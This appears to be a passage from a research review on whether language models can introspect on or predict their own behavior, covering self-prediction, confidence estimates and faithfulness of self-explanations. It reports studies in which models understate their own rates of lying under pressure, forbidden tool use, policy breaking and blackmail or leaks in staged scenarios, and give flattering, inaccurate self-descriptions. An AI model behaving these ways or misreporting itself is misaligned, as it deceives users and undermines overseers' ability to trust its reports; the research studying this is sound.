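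On the 294 sentence pairs where models disagreed enough to be informative, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its seed variants or other models in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by 0.03. All the correlations were low, none above 0.25, although the models were good at grammar on both measures.

The experimenters also adjusted for how closely the probabilities of A and B agreed. If models have privileged access, a model paired with itself should score higher than this agreement predicts. After the adjustment, a model paired with itself scored about 0.05 lower than pairs of unrelated models or models from the same family, so the self-advantage was smaller than similarity would predict.

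A second experiment tested word prediction instead of grammar. The models had to choose which of two words better continues a text. The texts came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, with 1,000 items of each kind. The last two kinds have no correct answer, so models cannot agree on them just because they all answer correctly. The result was the same for all four kinds, and it held among the large models alone.

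This is good evidence that similarity can account for an apparent self-advantage. It is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, because their models also predicted themselves poorly before training, and Song, Mahowald and Hu tested only models without that training. Also, "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English. Linguists treat a speaker's answer as a report on the speaker's internal grammar, but a model can answer correctly from what it has read about grammar, without using its own probabilities. A closer test would train two seed variants on the answers of one of them and check whether that one still predicted them better.

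### Learned abstractions without awareness

Lindsey takes a position between the two sides, arguing that language models model themselves better than they model others because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions (the concepts and associations it acquired in training). But on this view, the results do not show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes things.

This reading fits the evidence better than either of the others. It explains why a model trained only on its most likely answers can still predict the less likely ones in roughly the right proportions, since the network that makes the prediction has the same tendencies as the network that gives the answer. Its account of what happens inside the model is the same as the similarity objection's, so the remaining disagreement is over whether to call this access privileged. An unrelated model lacks these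 abstractions, but a seed variant probably has most of them, so the privilege is a matter of degree.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly concludes from the wider literature that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Surface cues and the limits of behavioral evidence

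A test that seems to require access to internal states may be solvable from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined a method by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which experimenters sort sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produces in a model. The model sees labeled examples and has to label new sentences. Models do this well above chance, which looks like knowledge of their own activations.

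Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. These classifiers matched or beat the models. The researchers also shuffled the labels used to define the groups, so that the groups still corresponded to a direction in the model's activations but no longer to the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell nearly to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

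The same problem appears in a test of conflicting beliefs where, for example, a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France and the prompt supports Rome. The model has to predict which of three classes describes how strongly each belief registers in its own network. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the belief it had learned. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

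*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed such cues by holding the text constant. It tested whether models can control their activations, which is a different ability from predicting behavior. A model had to output the same sentence 50 times and raise a score after each attempt, without being told that the score was computed from its activations, for example from how positive the sentence appeared in them. In the reported sentiment results, the activations drifted in the positive direction even when the experimenters rewarded the negative direction or gave random scores. The feedback had small effects on some models, but these were not consistent across models and datasets.

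Reports of injected concepts are harder to explain through surface cues, because the experimenter changes the network and not the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept that these tests involve privileged access, but they doubt that the models detect the injection itself, since a model might detect only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated network and no manipulation, they failed to tell the two manipulations apart. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used, and those models may do better.

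They also argue, more generally, that accurate reports can never establish second-order computation. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number passes a threshold. Its reports could be very reliable and would depend causally on its internal state, but the program would not represent anything about itself. A model that truly monitored its states could give the same reports. To tell them apart, we would need experiments in which the two would behave differently, and eventually evidence from inside the network.

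If this is right, better self-prediction scores could never show introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense. They could still show privileged access, which may be all that matters to a developer who wants to know what a model will do.

### Predicting whether one's own answer will be right

Models can also predict whether they will answer a question correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and trained models to estimate the probability that an answer would be correct, which they called P(IK), for "I know". One model estimated an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

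A model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, called P(IK), may reflect only how hard the question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design trained on different data. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on trivia questions that only A could answer and 40.8% on questions that only model B could answer. B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only B could answer and 40.9% on those only A could answer. So the estimates contain something specific to each model, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

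They also tested cross-prediction between A and B, which are much more alike than GPT-4o and Llama. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a question the target model gets right above one it gets wrong (0.5 is chance). A and B predicted A's success equally well, at 0.863, so A had no advantage in predicting itself. B had a small advantage, predicting its own success at 0.872 compared with 0.846 for A's predictions of B.

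Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, investigated why such advantages are so hard to find. Using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. One probe used that model's own activations, and others used the activations of different models processing the same question.

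On full test sets, reading the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage over reading another model's. But the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, the model's own activations gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but gave no advantage in math.

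The difference makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a math problem depends mostly on the problem. The factual advantage was also absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as we might expect if it comes from retrieving a memory. But the advantage need not involve inspecting the memory itself. Lindsey cites a case study in which a model had one mechanism for recognizing whether it knew of someone or something, and a separate one for retrieving the facts.

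The advantage is small, however. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model as another observer, Gemma's own activations beat the best outside ones by 0.034 on one set of trivia questions. Their reported percentages imply scores of roughly 0.53 and 0.50, so even the better probe was barely above chance. Their selection of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because any sign that the outside model will succeed now suggests the wrong prediction about Gemma. This probably makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary questions, though it can't be the whole explanation, since the math problems had the same bias and showed no advantage. Because Ashuach and colleagues read the activations with probes and never asked the models for a forecast, we don't know whether a model could use this information to say which questions it will get right.

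## Predicting one's own general tendencies

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about how often it gives in to users who are wrong, or breaks rules under pressure, than about its answer to one particular prompt. These rates are harder for a model to predict than its individual answers.

When experimenters ask a model how often it drops correct answers about law after a user objects, they give it no actual law problem or objection to start responding to. The model may instead rely on something it has learned about itself, or on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Because assistants are alike in many ways, a forecast based on the general picture can be fairly accurate without any self-knowledge.

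### Asking with more and less information

Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to separate these two sources. They used nine evaluations and twelve models, counting three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) twice, once with written reasoning and once without. Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the subjects of an exam, and the main score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across those conditions. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 means they don't track it. They settled the wording of their questions using one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the forecasts once on the rest.

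When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own rates were nearly useless, with an average correlation of +0.04. The forecasts were highly repeatable, so random answering does not explain the failure. The correlation rose to +0.19 when each model was given its own measured rates in other conditions. It reached +0.24 when each model was given the exact test items, one at a time, and its forecasts were averaged within each condition.

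A model's own record was no more useful to it than to another model. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, read the same records and reached +0.28. In a separate check, each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. They forecast no better from their own records (+0.24) than from the others' (+0.25).

### Taking the model out of the question

The most informative control, the *generic-subject control*, keeps the test items but asks what "capable AI agents in general" would do. It scored +0.28, while the same question about the model itself scored +0.24. The difference could easily be chance, but its 95% interval (−0.10 to +0.03, self minus generic) suggests that any advantage from self-knowledge is small.

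Blandfort and Pawar predicted the target model's behavior better still (+0.35) by averaging the other models' forecasts of their own behavior. Some of this improvement comes from averaging, since the errors of several forecasters partly cancel out. Comparing forecasts one model at a time is fairer. Each model's forecasts correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and at +0.25 with the behavior of other models, a self-advantage of only +0.02.

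A model asked about AI agents in general might still internally compute what it would output itself and report on that (*self-simulation*), especially if the instructions address it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions in the third person, and the choice of subject still made no difference. The model could still be self-simulating, because it reads the test item and may begin to answer it. In another check, models had to predict how a named model would do on exam questions, and their forecasts fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). So there may be some self-simulation in all these answers, whoever the question is about. But if it contributed much, a model's forecasts would fit its own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior, and in the final test they did not.

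### How much there is to know

A model can't show self-knowledge by predicting behavior that all models share. If every model finds the same exam subjects hard, a model can predict its own scores from general knowledge of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of each behavior is specific to the model.

Blandfort and Pawar first have to allow for measurement error. If a model gives way 20% of the time in law and they test it on 20 questions, they may well observe 10% or 30%, so even a forecaster who knew the true rates would not match the measurements perfectly. The correlation that this forecaster would achieve is the *noise ceiling*, c. They estimate it by simulating repeated measurements, and they drop any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, because at that point error accounts for half of the measured variation.

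They then correlate the model's rates with the average rates of the other models, which gives r_pool. The share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r_pool / c)²

Dividing r_pool by the ceiling c corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the share of reliable variation that the model has in common with the other models. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, that share is (0.6 / 0.9)² = 0.44, so the remaining 56% is specific to the model. If r_pool were 0.85 and c were 0.87, only about 5% would be. The estimate depends on which other models are in the comparison. It is also an upper bound on what a model could know, because the model may be unable to report some of its peculiarities.

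The table sets these shares beside the correlations for forecasts made with the exact test items.

| Behavior | Model-specific share | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Giving way to a user's objection | Intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
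| Lying under pressure | Intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts in staged scenarios | Not reported | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
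| Average | | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

We can learn little from the first two rows because there was hardly anything model-specific to find. Demographic bias is the best test because models differ a lot on it, each correlation covers 33 conditions, and one short prompt contains everything the model needs. Asking about the model itself gave no advantage there.

Models did better when asked about themselves in the two airline evaluations, which are among those where there is most to know about a model's behavior. But each correlation is based on only seven conditions, and the model saw only the start of an interaction that could run to 40 steps. The study's evidence is therefore weakest for long tasks with tools, where developers would most like to rely on a model's forecasts.

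Forecasts made with the exact items did add a little information beyond the average behavior of other models (partial correlation +0.12, interval +0.05 to +0.20). But Blandfort and Pawar point out that a careful reader of the items could supply this information without knowing anything about the model.

### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself changes its answers but does not make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the evaluation predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). When models were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so its findings are less certain than the claims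 they had fixed in advance.

When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and forecast exactly 0%, but it seems to estimate a frequency when asked about assistants in general. In 27% of paired items, models forecast zero for themselves and a higher figure for AI agents in general, while the reverse happened in 3%.

A model can deny a behavior more strongly when the behavior is described in more detail. Given a loose description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would choose the over-rewarded answers 75% of the time on average. When it was told explicitly that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its forecast fell to 0%.

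Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question where direct measurement is impossible. It removes much of the bias toward flattering answers, but it does not reduce the average size of the error. For predictions made from a description, the average error was 27 percentage points with the generic question and 25 with the question about the model itself.

### No clear gain from stronger models

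Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with smaller ones on four evaluations. The correlation between forecasts made from a description and the models' actual behavior was 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The top of that interval is about four times the average score for such forecasts, so the result doesn't show that scale makes no difference. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to rule out any improvement above 0.05 but report that they could not.

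The study found that written reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behavior from the exact items. But it also improved their answers about AI agents in general, so the improvement was not specific to the self. The study used only light reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Training that moves its own target

Binder and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can teach a model to predict its individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach models to predict how often they give an answer. They measured how often four models answered "yes" to families of questions, trained each model to report its own rates, and tested it on new categories. They scored how well each model predicted its bias toward "yes", meaning how much more often it endorses a behavior when doing so requires answering "yes" rather than "no". All four models improved. The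 correlation between predicted and measured bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The difficulty is that the training alters the same network that produces the behavior. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 40% of some family of questions, and experimenters train it to report 40%. The training may also nudge it into answering "yes" 55% of the time. Its report is then right about the earlier model and wrong about the present one, and another round with 55% as the label may move the behavior again. Write M₀ for the original model, M for the current one and b(M) for M's behavior. One round of training produces

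G(M) = finetune(M₀, b(M))

and the reports it teaches are accurate only if b(G(M)) = b(M). Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts correlated more strongly with the old behavior it had learned from (0.95) than with its behavior when measured again (0.85). Llama's behavior changed most, by about 27 points, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes the model as it was before training. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, because Llama's forecasts correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74). Forecasts therefore don't always lag behind behavior, but the behavior has to be measured again after training to find out whether they do.

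Training can also make a model more typical, which makes it easier for anyone to predict. After training, Gemma-4-31B's forecasts of its own demographic bias improved by 0.41, but predictions of Gemma's bias from the average behavior of other models also improved, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The corresponding gain was positive for all four models, but training did not consistently improve forecasts of their own exam accuracy or sycophancy.

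Training models to forecast their single answers also did little to improve their forecasts of rates. Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues, and raised accuracy on single answers from 46% to 74% for Llama and from 34% to 70% for Qwen3-30B. When the models forecast their rates from a description, the correlation with their actual rates barely changed for Llama (from 0.18 to 0.19) and rose only slightly for Qwen (from 0.13 to 0.20). Good forecasts of single answers are therefore not evidence that a model knows its general tendencies.

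Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason. The forward pass that produces an answer also contains information about that answer, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to report it. But a rate across many situations depends on how the network would respond to each one, so no single forward pass contains it. Fine-tuning can only teach the model to associate certain kinds of question with certain numbers. Those associations would not carry over to new kinds of question, which is consistent with the narrow gains.

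Blandfort and Pawar present this as a hypothesis, and it does not explain why training on single answers did not help much when a model saw the exact items one at a time. The correlation rose only from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama and fell from 0.20 to 0.14 for Gemma, even though the experimenters did the averaging and the model never had to represent a rate. Their explanation is that these forecasts already use the model's processing of the item, and that random variation between responses limits them. They propose testing the hypothesis by training probes to read a model's rates from its activations.

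### Tendencies that models can describe

Other experiments have found that some models can correctly describe their own tendencies. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing the behavior. One set of examples favored a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, another contained code with security flaws, and a third showed the model playing a game in which it had to get the user to say a particular word without using the word itself. The trained models could then describe these habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and states, "The code I write is insecure."

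*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three settings with open models and asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models described their training correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 82% about code, and 68% to 72% about the word game. A much smaller change to the network, confined to one layer, worked almost as well, as did a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that the experimenters add to the network's activations for every prompt.

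The steering vector suggests that a constant push toward risk could make a model both choose risky lotteries and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. Its description would be accurate because it has the same cause as the behavior, and the model would not need to have kept track of its choices. The effect was specific to each behavior. Vectors from the risk setting produced correct descriptions of insecure code in only about 20% of answers.

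If this explanation is right, Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis needs a qualification. A model may be able to report a tendency that applies everywhere, because the tendency can be present in every forward pass as a constant influence, but a set of rates that differ by exam subject cannot be present in this way.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change along with larger changes in their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then trained the harmful models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of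 their responses.

The self-ratings were less accurate after the repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia answers scored 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.62. After the repair, which trained them on correct answers, they still scored 0.43 but rated themselves only 0.14. Vaugrante and colleagues scored the worst of ten responses to each prompt, which may account for part of this gap. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

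### Stated preferences and advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found much stronger agreement between what models say they prefer and what they do. They asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every possible pair from a set of 72, and ranked the entities by their answers. They separately asked which entity in each pair a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they preferred less.

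Preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity. Two of the five models did slightly better for entities they preferred, and one of those improved from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks with tools, preferences had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to find a weak one. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in such a task does depend on who receives the donation.

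The near-perfect agreement on donations probably arises largely because the two questions are so similar. A model can answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" by making nearly the same judgment about the two entities, without knowing its habits as an adviser. Blandfort and Pawar also object that this kind of research lacks a baseline that excludes the model being tested. If models tend to like the same entities, one model's preferences will predict another model's advice too.

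Models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior much less closely when the question is more general. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned statements from psychological questionnaires into requests for advice and put them to 25 models. The models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option. Slama and colleagues also studied advice, so the type of behavior can't explain why the results differ. A general statement about impulsiveness leaves far more room for a mismatch than a preference between two named entities.

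Questionnaires designed for humans may also describe language models badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote one about behaviors typical of language models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their responses. Human raters could reliably tell which models were more cautious, but the models' reports of their own caution had a correlation of −0.14 with those ratings. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although with only 25 models even that could be chance.

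Models can answer preference questions consistently and still behave differently from their answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices correctly predicted 94% of their further choices, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in strategic games. The models gave less weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than their answers to preference questions suggested, so their self-descriptions were again more flattering than their behavior.

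### Reports in the same conversation and in a new one

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviors and then tested those behaviors, either in the same conversation or in a new one. They varied the temperature, random seed and instructions, and correlated each model's self-reports with its behavior across these settings.

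| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the self-reports no longer matched the behavior once the questionnaire was out of the conversation. The self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but the behavior was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behavior. A model that has just endorsed standing firm may do so because its answer is in its input, in which case the report partly produces the behavior it seems to predict.

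For implicit bias, the correlation between self-report and behavior was stable but in the wrong direction. The stronger a model's reported intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its responses were. Kocielnik and colleagues note that people sometimes show the same reversal.

Honesty provides the strongest support for self-reports, because most of the correlation remained in a new conversation. But the researchers call this result provisional, and it doesn't hold for every model. Across all four behaviors, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

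### Why the studies disagree

Priming can't explain the difference between Blandfort and Pawar's results and those of Slama and colleagues, since both studies kept the report and the behavior in separate queries. Question format may explain some of it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual practice of forcing models to choose between two options, and Blandfort and Pawar mostly ask for percentages. But when Blandfort and Pawar too asked models which of two situations was more likely to produce a behavior, the correlation was still only +0.22.

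Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Slama and colleagues ask whether a model's statements predict its behavior at all, and by that standard Blandfort and Pawar's +0.24 is also a modest success. It looks like a failure only when compared with the +0.28 for the generic question. We don't know how many of the positive results would still count as successes if they were compared with a generic question too.

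The size of the differences between behaviors also matters. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that ranged from almost harmless to very harmful, and a rough sense of one's own character is enough to rank them. Blandfort and Pawar, by contrast, asked models to rank dozens of situations in which their behavior might differ by only a few points.

Betley and colleagues' results are the hardest to explain by general knowledge of AI assistants. Most assistants do not set out to write insecure code, so a model relying on that knowledge would give the wrong answer about itself. However, the fine-tuning may also have changed what the model predicts about assistants in general. Experimenters could check by asking the trained model whether AI assistants in general write insecure code. If it answers that they write secure code but it does not, its answer is specific to itself, unlike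 most of the forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

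## Predicting what would change one's answer

A model can know exactly what it will do and still be wrong about what its behavior depends on. In a case found by Karvonen and colleagues, a user gives Qwen3-8B a list of 14 shows and asks for a short story about two of them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 runs, so it could have predicted this choice perfectly. In its written reasoning, the model attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But when the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 runs, although the show was as popular as before.

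We can't check a model's explanation of its behavior directly, because we can't look up the true cause. But an explanation usually implies something about how the model will respond to other prompts. If popularity explains why a model chose an item from a list, reordering the list should rarely change the choice, and anyone can test this by counting how often it does. Under the standard researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Changing the prompt shows which parts of it matter, but not how the network uses them.

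### What a coding error depended on

The function in Gemma-3-27B's coding error multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, because the fraction is always below 1. Gemma usually gives the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" nearly eliminated the error, but this edit alone doesn't show whether one of the two words was enough to cause it. Further edits gave these approximate error rates:

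| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The function appears without the surrounding code | 93% |
| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

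The error depends mainly on two parameter names that together suggest a lower and an upper limit. Even a comment explaining what they really do hardly helps.

Karvonen and colleagues turn such edits into yes-or-no questions, which they ask the model after its original answer. Each question states how often the behavior occurs, describes an edit, and asks whether the edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer for removing the surrounding code is "no", because that edit changed the rate by only about 6 points. The "no" cases are plausible, since they come from hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing.

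The gap between the two thresholds (at least 50 points for "yes", at most 15 for "no") makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. With 30 responses per prompt, a behavior with a true rate of 50% can easily come out at 40% or 60%, so many labels near the 30-point line would be wrong. However, the gap also means that the test contains no moderate effects, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

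### Training on thousands of edits

To collect many such cases, Karvonen and colleagues sampled responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 identified unexpected behaviors and tested edits on each. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions about its own behavior, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model did this investigation itself, so its improvement can't come from copying a stronger model's findings.

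The training generalized to quite different kinds of prompts. Both trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts (within 0.03 AUROC), both on new conversations of the original kind and on conversations staged by an automated auditing tool.

The effect of training also carried over to planted hints, with uneven results. In one test, a user asks whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly and adds an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it did not, which is better than Opus (67% and 12%). On exam questions with hints, however, it still wrongly predicted a change in 53% of the cases where the hint made no difference, compared with 10% for Opus. Qwen3.5-397B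 had the opposite problem, and even after training it predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict.

Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models worse at it, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

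A model could learn all this from its record without drawing on anything inside itself. That would fit what Karvonen and colleagues found when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples (23,944 about each model): neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Tools that translate a network's activations into words didn't help Opus predict Gemma. It scored 0.814 from transcripts alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with the tools.

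The choice of test items may have favored outsiders, though. The researchers kept only behaviors with a concrete cause, which a careful reader might work out. On the vaguer cases they filtered out, the trained Qwen3-8B beat Opus by 0.848 to 0.822. Inside information would be most useful on those cases, and the comparison between Qwen and Llama left them out. But Qwen's lead over Opus may also come from its training record, in which case a trained Llama would share it.

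### Explaining one's own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a clear self-advantage for the same pair of models. The researchers trained models to give three types of explanation:

- A *feature description* says what kind of input a certain direction in the network's activations responds to. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
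- An *activation patching* forecast says what happens when an experimenter replaces some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The output might stay "France" or change to "Italy".
- An *input ablation* forecast says what happens when part of the prompt is missing. The experimenters add a hint such as "Hint: A" to an exam question, and the model has to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

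The table gives the results for the second and third types when Qwen3-8B is the model being explained. A forecast counts as fully correct only if it is right about both whether the output changes and what the new output is. The other score (F1, out of 100) covers only whether the output changes.

| Forecast about Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
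| Activation patching, fully correct | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching, whether the output changes | 80.2 | 73.9 | 24.4 |
| Input ablation, fully correct | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Input ablation, whether the output changes | 87.0 | 70.5 | 44.4 |

Twenty-five percentage points is a large advantage for the hint task. But the researchers compared Qwen only with Llama here, so a model may still predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it.

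For feature descriptions, they did include close relatives of the target, and the relatives did just as well. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing its own features, while the previous version of the model scored 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B, a far more capable model, scored 74.1 at best. The researchers conclude that explanations improve as the explaining model's activations become more similar to the target's. I see no reason to think the target has any advantage over its relatives beyond this similarity.

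### Forecasts that outgrow their labels

The labels in these experiments describe the target's behavior before training, but training a model to explain its behavior can change that behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined whether the trained model then describes its old or new behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on fixed labels while penalizing changes in its ordinary answers, but some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behavior implied different forecasts, the model's forecasts fit the new behavior better in 79% of cases for exam hints, 82% for verdicts on Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its forecasts fit the old behavior better.

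Guo and colleagues also replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy in predicting itself fell from 88% to 69%, but its forecasts still matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to answer nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, without any example forecasts about them. The model then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how its answers to those questions would change without a hint. A model without the nonsense training predicted these changes only at chance level.

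Guo and colleagues swapped activations between pairs of prompts at many points in the network and measured the effect on both the answer and the forecast. Swaps that moved the answer also moved the forecast in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty). So the forecast probably reuses much of the computation that produces the answer. This is better evidence for self-simulation than accuracy scores are. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a penalty on changes in behavior, but it did not improve their model's forecasts, as we might expect if those forecasts relied on the record instead.

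### Explanations that help an observer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the models explain their answers and somebody else makes the forecast. Eighteen models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of patients, employees and others, and explained each answer. Another model, acting as observer, then predicted what the first model would answer in a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details. The observer always saw the original answer, and made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers score the explanations by their *normalized simulatability gain*,

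NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the observers' accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. They could have added at most 28.8 points and added about 10.3, so the NSG is 36%. Across all 18 models it ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 (Gemma 3) to 4.3 (GPT-5) points of NSG. By my calculation, this is only about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy, and the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

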